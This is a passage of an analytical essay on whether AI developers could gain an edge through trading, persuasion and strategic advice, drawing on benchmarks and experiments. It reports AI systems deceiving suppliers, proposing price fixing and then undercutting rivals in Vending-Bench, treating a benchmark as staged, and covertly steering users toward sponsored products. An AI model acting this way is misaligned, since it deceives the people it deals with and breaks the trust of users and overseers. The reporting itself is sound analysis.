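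The predictions worked best for small companies and bad news, and small companies' shares are expensive to trade in bulk. In a later version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that the returns declined as more people adopted language models, as Grossman and Stiglitz would have expected.

Lopez-Lira and Tang used headlines published after the model's training data ended. Many other experiments are backtests, which run a strategy on past prices, and these can be badly misleading for language models. If a model was trained on text up to 2025, that text covered the pandemic and the rise of Nvidia's shares. When a researcher asks the model to pick shares as though it were January 2020, its picks may reflect that later information rather than an ability to forecast.

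Remembering even a small share of past outcomes can make a model look much more profitable in a backtest than it would be in live trading. Suppose a model can predict whether a share will rise or fall 51% of the time, but remembers the outcome in one case out of ten. It will score 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 51%, or about 56%, in the backtest. If the share moves 1% a day, the model's true skill would earn about 5% a year before costs, but the backtest would show about 30%. Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably help. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could still recall past economic figures after being told not to use later knowledge.

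Newer tests therefore use prices from after the models' training data ends, or run live. StockBench (2025) gave models an imaginary $100,000 to invest in 20 large American companies over four months of 2025. Each day the models received prices, company accounts and news, and chose what to buy or sell. Most struggled to beat buying and holding the shares, though several did somewhat better.

LiveTradeBench (2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on American shares and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Models that ranked highly on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not trade better than the others. In the earlier formula, picking shares seems to have a low *b*, meaning that a gain in general ability adds little to the score.

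Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 had eight leading models trade American technology shares with real money. Each model received $10,000 for each of four two-week contests with different rules. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in a contest where it had information on its rivals' performance. It made only 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Bloomberg also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 such competitions and found that the typical model made money in only two.

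Two weeks is far too short to measure skill. Consider a portfolio that swings by about 30% a year, with a true edge of 10% a year, which most fund managers would love to have. In two weeks, the edge contributes 0.4%, while luck typically moves the result by about 6% in either direction. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 36 years to distinguish this edge from luck:

years needed = (2 × yearly volatility ÷ yearly edge)² = (2 × 30 ÷ 10)² = 36

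Medallion could show its skill much sooner because it made thousands of small bets, so good and bad luck largely cancelled out. Alpha Arena's models mostly bet on the same few technology shares, so their 32 results amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests. The contest is better evidence of specific bad habits, such as trading too often and choosing the wrong trade sizes, than of a permanent lack of ability. Developers have also replaced most of the models in these tests with newer ones.

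None of the contests gave a model what a professional trader has. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that models need sophisticated supporting software and data "to even give them a chance". A developer would presumably supply both and use the model for research, which looks more promising than giving it an account to trade. Mannix (2026) reported in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that progress in mathematics had made it plausible for models to help with trading research.

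But private data may matter more than a better general model. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested models on six kinds of judgment that investors make about documents, such as whether an article matters to an executive. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the best leading model got 78.2% right. A freely available Chinese model, trained further on the judgments of Bridgewater's own investors, got 84.7% and cost almost 14 times less to run. It did better because it had learned from judgments that nobody had published. However, both companies had an interest in that result, and the test measured how well the models read documents, not whether they could trade profitably.

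Trading firms are also unusually well prepared to compete with an AI developer, because they have their own computers, private data and decades of experience. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* lists XTX Markets, Hudson River Trading and JPMorgan Chase among the firms with their own AI laboratories. First-year pay for people with machine learning doctorates is typically $450,000 to $650,000.

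But competition among AI traders might not remove all the profit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs did not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under normal competition.

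The programs learned to trade less aggressively in two ways. In some markets, they held back as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same, and traded aggressively if that changed. In noisier markets, they learned to avoid aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses, and never found out that it would have been profitable. In both cases, prices reflected less information. These were simple learning programs in an artificial market, and language models may behave differently. If the effect is real, it would raise profits for all the AI traders, which would do little to put one developer ahead of the others.

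### Betting on one's own releases

A developer does have information that no trading firm can match, because it knows what it is about to release. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that an inventor can profit without selling the invention. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years in court trying to collect from people who copied it. But he could have foreseen that the machine would change the value of cotton-growing land and of the businesses that stored and shipped cotton. He could have bought what was going to rise before announcing the machine.

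In Hirshleifer's analysis, an inventor who trades on the price changes an invention will cause wants people to copy it, because copying moves the prices. The inventor's profit can exceed the invention's value to society, since it comes from price changes that make other people poorer.

AI news moves prices. In another Reuters report, Sen (2026) lists worries about AI's effect on software companies among the causes of repeated sell-offs in early 2026. The best-known case is from January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% in a day as investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap and capable model. Someone who had sold $1 billion of Nvidia shares short the day before would have made about $170 million.

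DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, so even DeepSeek would have had trouble predicting which day prices would fall. Such bets also depend on occasional surprises, and other traders would start watching a developer's positions for hints once they knew about them. The largest profits would come from a release important enough to change the value of whole industries. A developer expecting one could spend months buying shares in chip and electricity companies, whose markets are so big that it could buy a lot without being noticed.

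American law generally prohibits trading on secret information only when the trader deceives someone to whom it owes a duty, such as an employer or the shareholders of the company whose shares it trades. A company planning a takeover can usually buy some of the target's shares before announcing its bid, because the plan is its own. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably bet against a software company before releasing a competing product.

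A developer couldn't legally trade on confidential information from a customer or supplier, or lie about a model to move a price. Trading in its own shares while hiding important news would also be illegal, which became relevant to Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. Employees who bet on their employer's secrets for their own gain would be taking information that belongs to the company. In 2024, a jury found a drug-company employee liable for buying options on a similar company's shares after he learned that his own employer was about to be bought.

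European Union law is stricter because its ban on insider trading doesn't depend on a breach of duty. Buyers can act on their own plans to buy shares, but a secret product release that would clearly move another company's share price might count as inside information. Whether a developer can legally trade on its own release plans may therefore depend on where it trades, and courts have rarely had to apply these rules to AI releases.

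### High-Flyer and Situational Awareness

High-Flyer, the firm behind DeepSeek, is the closest example of an AI developer with a trading business. Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in the mid-2010s, and at its peak in 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion). It bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its trading research before the United States restricted their sale to China, and these later helped DeepSeek get started.

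Trading is an unreliable source of money, even for a developer that spends far less than OpenAI. High-Flyer apologised to investors for heavy losses at the end of 2021. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek's language models have since given High-Flyer an edge in trading, or that High-Flyer bet on Nvidia's fall. DeepSeek also gives its models away, which would be an odd choice if they gave High-Flyer a valuable secret advantage.

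Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written about the race for superintelligence, instead used his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to bet that AI would need enormous quantities of chips, memory and electricity. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund, which had eight employees, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and reached a peak of $45 billion. In July, AI shares fell, banks demanded more cash, and the fund had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares to Citadel.

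The fund was using borrowed money, which can ruin an investor even if they turn out to be right. Suppose someone has $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the investor loses $60 and has $40 left. If the shares then recover completely, the investor regains the $60, unless the bank has already forced a sale. Some of the fund's former holdings did recover soon after it sold them.

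Situational Awareness lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. Both figures can be true because £100 invested in the fund grew to £539 by June and then shrank to about £189, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

*AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) emphasizes the fund's use of Anthropic's model. That spending is about $18 million a year, which is tiny for a fund of that size. The losses came from leverage and timing, so they are little evidence of whether Claude is good at choosing shares. The more useful lesson for a developer is the risk of betting on AI shares. A developer knows most about AI, but its revenue and ability to raise money already depend on enthusiasm for AI. If it also traded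 heavily in AI shares, a fall in that enthusiasm would hurt its revenue, fundraising and trading account at the same time.

No leading developer is publicly known to trade on financial markets with its own models. A small, secret trading desk is possible, especially at a company that doesn't publish accounts. A trading operation large enough to pay for training runs would be much harder to hide at Anthropic or Google, which must report their finances to shareholders.

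Developers' visible business in financial markets is selling to traders. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a product for investment banking and research on shares. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to build an AI risk analyst with Millennium, a hedge fund with more than $92 billion, according to Perfil's *Millennium y Anthropic desarrollarán un analista de riesgos basado en inteligencia artificial*. It partnered with another hedge fund, ExodusPoint, in September, according to Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*. If Anthropic opened its own trading desk, it would compete with these customers, who would have good reason to stop sending it their research.

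## Could superior persuasion give a developer lasting influence?

Persuasion might be an easier use for a better model than trading. A trading desk competes with professionals who have their own models and private data, while most people who read a company's messages have neither. In the January story, the developer wanted voters to approve a data centre. It might also want shoppers to choose its products, or a regulator to approve a merger.

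Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion. Fewer measure whether it changes how people vote, donate or buy, and a change of opinion doesn't always change behavior. Persuasion may be most valuable when it wins over the few people who make a decision, such as regulators, investors or large customers, but there is hardly any evidence on that.

### AI against champion debaters

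The best evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They talked to either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

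The researchers gave the humans plenty of help. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive ones. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations.

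| Persuader | Average change in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models did no better than the coached debaters. This restriction cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very poor at noticing when a persuader had made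 things up.

If AI is more persuasive than human debaters because it is faster, that advantage won't help one developer stay ahead of the others. Every developer's model can produce a page of arguments in seconds, and so can models that anyone can download.

### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

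A persuader that is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature.

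The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with a petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with it. If a developer tuned its model on opinion surveys, the survey results could therefore be a poor guide to how people act, just as AlphaChip's score was a poor guide to the finished chip.

Purchases are the most commercially useful behaviour to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book with either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% when the assistant tried to persuade them. Most did not notice the assistant steering them, and labelling books as "Sponsored" made no significant difference.

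Votes are harder to study because the ballot is secret. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people before and after a conversation how they would vote. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

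People who had heard an AI's case for a candidate were more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than people who had heard its case for the opponent. The difference was 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States, 8 to 10 in a similar Canadian experiment and 6 to 9 in a Polish one. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

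### Does a better model persuade better?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the possible sources of a lead in persuasion. In the study, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to the largest available in early 2025.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points to the change in opinion. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. If the trend for size held, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing to get the same gain from a larger model.

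The researchers then tried a cheap method that a follower could copy. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to leading developers' models, so it would tend to narrow their lead.

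A follower could collect the conversations cheaply. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that a campaign can pay someone on a survey website about $2.39 to talk to a chatbot. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost around $135,000.

Some evidence suggests that general progress makes models more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that they did better. On immigration, the newer models raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement to recent gains in general ability.

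But a lead in persuasion could be fragile. In the later of the researchers' two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model overall and Grok 4 the least, with average effects of 18.7 and 11.8 points. GPT-5 was in between. Its effect was 11.0 points when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and 20.4 when they simply told it to be persuasive, which was higher than Claude's with either instruction. Changing GPT-5's instructions therefore made a difference of 9.4 points, compared with 6.9 between the most and least persuasive models.

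A future model might still find arguments that no person or present model would think of. The size trend comes from old models, and developers have since improved their models in ways that training size doesn't capture. There may also be a limit to how far even the best argument can move people. For now, greater general ability seems to bring a modest gain in persuasion, and rivals have cheap ways to match it.

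### From one conversation to an electorate

A persuasive conversation changes a vote only if the voter has the conversation and it still affects them on election day. The number of votes gained is

votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × effect × share of the effect that lasts

In several of the experiments, a conversation moved support by about 13 points at first, but most of this effect seems to fade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that an effect of about 13 points had fallen to 5, or 38% of its original size, after five weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the contest with the debaters. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had become too small to detect.

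Votes for president are harder to change. In the American experiment, a conversation raised a candidate's support by at most about 2 points compared with people's earlier answers. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect on attitudes lasted more than a month. If the same fraction held for votes, about 0.7 points would remain.

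Chen, Kalla and colleagues provide a realistic low figure for the share of people who will have a conversation with a chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to anyone who talked to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot.

| Share of the 100,000 voters who have the conversation | Votes gained on the data centre, after five weeks | Votes gained on the data centre, after five to ten months | Votes gained in a presidential election, after a month |
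|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (advertising) | 45 | 17 | 6 |
| 10% | 500 | 190 | 70 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 950 | 350 |

With advertising alone, the developer would run out of people willing to talk after spending a few thousand dollars and gaining 45 votes. If half the voters had the conversation, the developer could win a fairly close vote on the data centre. Any of these numbers would matter in a presidential election only if it were very close, as it was in 2000. George W. Bush won Florida that year, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million, or 9 per 100,000.

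Even these small numbers may be too high, because real voters may not respond like paid survey participants. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) gives a best estimate of zero for the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. That estimate draws on 49 field experiments, most on ordinary campaigns and all conducted before modern chatbots.

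Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe an exception in a short guide for campaigners. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual method. A model that made such experiments cheap might help a campaign more than one that wrote better arguments.

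Cost estimates are just as sensitive to how well persuasion works outside a survey. Chen, Kalla and colleagues calculated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well on real voters as on survey participants, but that the videos would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest figure suggested by any of the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median expert's figure of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its $74 figure would rise to more than $500.

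### A developer already has an audience

An AI developer may not need to advertise. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If half the voters already used a developer's assistant, the developer could in principle reach the last row of the table at almost no extra cost. The assistant could also talk to the same people again before the effect wore off.

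Nobody knows how much repetition would add. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers and pundits generally assume the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but build up over many. If that is true of chatbots, daily use could matter much more than one conversation. However, most people use an assistant to get something done, and many would be annoyed if it started a long political argument. A developer would probably have to persuade users through small changes to ordinary answers, and the experiments on long political conversations provide little evidence of how effective those changes would be.

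The developer would also know a lot about its users. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) cites laboratory studies in which messages worked better when researchers matched them to people's personalities. But in the *Levers* experiments, personal information added only 0.4 points on average. Those models had at most a participant's opinions, a short written explanation and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant might have years of someone's questions about their health, marriage and money, which could be far more useful for persuading them.

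Influence depends on reach as well as persuasiveness, and the company with the most users may not have the best model. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive. The gap between AI models fits this pattern. Claude's average effect was about 1.6 times Grok's, so a company with Grok's persuasiveness and twice Claude's audience would change more minds than Claude.

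Rivals could undo much of this influence. Opponents of the data centre could rent a similar model to argue against it, and a voter who heard both sides might end up with roughly the same view as before. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer would still have some power if both sides used its model, because it can decide which positions the model will argue for. A campaign that noticed it was at a disadvantage could switch to another company's model. The developer's power would therefore be greatest if it had no close rival, or if nobody could tell that its model was arguing less well for one side.

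Distrust of AI may protect people from persuasion less than expected. Chen, Kalla and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was a person, and found no significant difference in how much it persuaded them. Together with the failure of the "Sponsored" labels, this suggests that disclosure rules won't make each message much less persuasive.

Such rules could still limit what a developer does. European Union rules that took full effect in October 2025 require political advertisements to show who paid for them, and restrict the use of personal data in targeting them. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply. A developer that secretly steered its users would also risk losing them if journalists or researchers found out, and its customers are usually worth far more to it than the outcome of one local vote.

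### Winning over the people who decide

A small effect can matter much more when only a few people make the decision. Suppose five commissioners vote on the data centre, each with an independent 50% chance of approving it. If the developer can raise each commissioner's chance to 55%, its chance of getting a majority rises from 50% to 59%. Because the developer doesn't have to reach thousands of voters, it can spend weeks preparing for each meeting.

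But commissioners are not much like the people in the experiments, because they have staff, hear from opponents and usually know the subject. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The advantage was still clear in the second group, but the human debaters were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A lobbyist whom a commissioner has known for ten years and expects to deal with again may have more influence than any stranger. Researchers have not run a comparable experiment on regulators or investors making real decisions.

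A developer could use its model to prepare its lobbyists, who would still speak to officials themselves. The model could read a commissioner's past decisions, predict objections and draft replies. The commissioner would meet a person they trusted who was much better prepared than usual. This also gets around the limits on attention, because officials have to read submissions and hold hearings as part of their jobs. A rival or a campaign group could prepare the same way with a rented model, so the developer's advantage would depend on how much better its private model was at this work.

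### What developers have done with this ability

Most known political use of AI persuasion is by people other than the developers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These customers use a model for their own purposes, which gives its developer revenue rather than influence.

The clearest case of a developer's model pushing a political message on users came in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The case shows how easily someone inside a company can change what a model tells a very large audience. This change was clumsy, and people noticed it so quickly that it was in the news within a day. A subtler one might have lasted much longer.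 In the book experiment, when the researchers told the assistant to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of users correctly detected the steering.

Selling influence to advertisers is a more ordinary business. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and said the ads would not affect the chatbot's answers. The book experiment suggests why advertisers would pay more for ads that did affect them.

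There is no good public evidence that a leading developer has secretly used its assistant to win users over to its own political or commercial goals. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a chip factory, because covert persuasion is harder to see. Outsiders can test for a slant by asking an assistant the same question thousands of times, but a slant that appeared only for certain users would be harder to detect.

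When AI developers and their executives openly try to influence politics, they use conventional methods such as political donations. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side. Companies that could already win elections through their chatbots would have less reason to pay for television advertisements, although they might still choose advertisements because using chatbots this way would cause a scandal if discovered.

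## Does AI give a company or a state better strategy?

In the January story, the chief executive asks the model which supplier to buy and which rival to worry about. These are questions of strategy, which means choosing aims and committing resources to them when others will respond and the results will take a long time. Good strategic advice could be worth more to a developer than a better chip, because strategy determines how the company uses everything else it has.

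But skill at strategy is much harder to train and measure than skill at programming or chip layout, because feedback is slow and there are very few examples to learn from. Competitors also adapt to plans they have seen, so a plan that worked once may fail the second time. Suppose an executive gets 60% of big yes-or-no decisions right, where guessing would get 50%. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 100 decisions to distinguish this skill from luck, or a century at one decision a year. A developer would have the same problem testing whether its new model gave better advice than the old one.

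Researchers have therefore tested AI on parts of strategy where results come sooner, such as writing business plans, running a small shop, forecasting the news and playing war games.

### Business plans and business results

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans submitted to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. 250 people with investment experience rated either the original or the AI version of each plan, without knowing who had written it.

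The AI plans scored slightly higher, by 0.14 standard deviations, and raters were five percentage points more likely to recommend them. The gain came from the five plans the accelerator had rejected. On the five it had accepted, the AI versions scored no better than the entrepreneurs' own. In a second study, the model's scores for 138 plans were fairly similar to those of experienced investors, with a correlation of 0.52, but the investors may have been wrong about which companies would succeed.

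Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used real outcomes instead. They asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for products in advance. All the projects started after the models' training data ended. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. The best of three business-school-trained investors scored 0.45, the worst scored 0.04, and the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19.

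The gap between the best model and the best investor could still be luck (p = 0.063), and the comparison is between the best of about 20 models and the best of three people. The managers also did better than their score suggests. Their top five picks raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. Nobody on Kickstarter was trying to outwit the forecasters, as a business rival would.

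A model's general ability only roughly predicted how well it did. Claude models were near the bottom of the AI ranking despite high scores on common benchmarks, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a version nearly seven times its size. Of three standard benchmarks, only a set of expert-level reasoning questions clearly predicted how well models did. The evidence is thin, with 19 models and 30 projects, but it suggests that a better general model won't always judge businesses better.

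Better advice helps only if people choose well which suggestions to follow. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom got a business assistant based on GPT-4. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

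The executives of a leading developer are probably more like the second group. They also make much larger bets, so following one bad suggestion could cost them more than a year of good ones earned.

### Models that run a shop

Anthropic has let its own model make the decisions in a real but tiny business. In 2025, with help from the testing company Andon Labs, a version of Claude called Claudius began running a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost.

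Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Losing weeks became rare. Much of the improvement came from making Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, check prices and delivery times before it answered customers. Cash was less useful. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

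The shop still needed a lot of human help. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try a similar set-up with $1,000, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from September 2026, including four games in which three models ran competing machines at the same location.

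| | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with just over $8,000, about half of what GPT-6 Astra earned in September. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

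Competition reduced every model's earnings and narrowed the gaps between them. GPT-6 Sol's lead over Opus 5.5 fell from $5,193 when each ran alone to $2,436 when they competed. Four games is a small sample, but this is what one would expect when rivals can respond to the leader's prices.

Some of the profits came from conduct that could make a real company lose its suppliers or end up in court, so the simulated balances overstate what such a strategy is worth. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three competitors charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. It cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The three models tested in September did not fix prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

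A model can also do badly because its training data covered the test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged. It placed small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it would run a business it believed was real.

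### Forecasting events

Forecasting is the part of strategy where AI has done best. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting site, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but that on current trends AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state would restrict data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

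The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with a stronger group, superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction, and said the systems had probably caught up. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that this means the difference was too small to detect.

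Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. So outsiders using language models have been forecasting better than the leading developers' own products. A developer could build similar tools around a secret model, but it would be entering a field where small teams are already very good.

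The low price of AI forecasts may make more difference than their accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company that used to commission five forecasts a year could get one on every supplier, regulator and competitor each morning.

However, the cup covers only about four months, and many strategic decisions depend on what happens over several years. Strategists also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will cut its prices if the company builds a factory. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 thought AI was still behind the best people.

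Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Companies often cut prices because they are in trouble, so a forecaster may rightly predict low profits for companies that cut prices. That doesn't mean cutting prices would lower a healthy company's profits. A strategist needs to know what the decision itself would cause, which is harder to test because no one sees what would have happened under a different decision.

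### Diplomacy and war games

Unlike forecasting contests, board games and war games include opponents. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write their moves secretly and reveal them at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises.

In 2022 Meta published results for Cicero, a system that played the board game Diplomacy. It combined a language model with a separate program that predicted other players' moves and planned Cicero's own. Across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. In a 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed Cicero's success more to strong tactics than to skilful negotiation. Meta had trained Cicero on a large number of human games, and it could play only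 Diplomacy.

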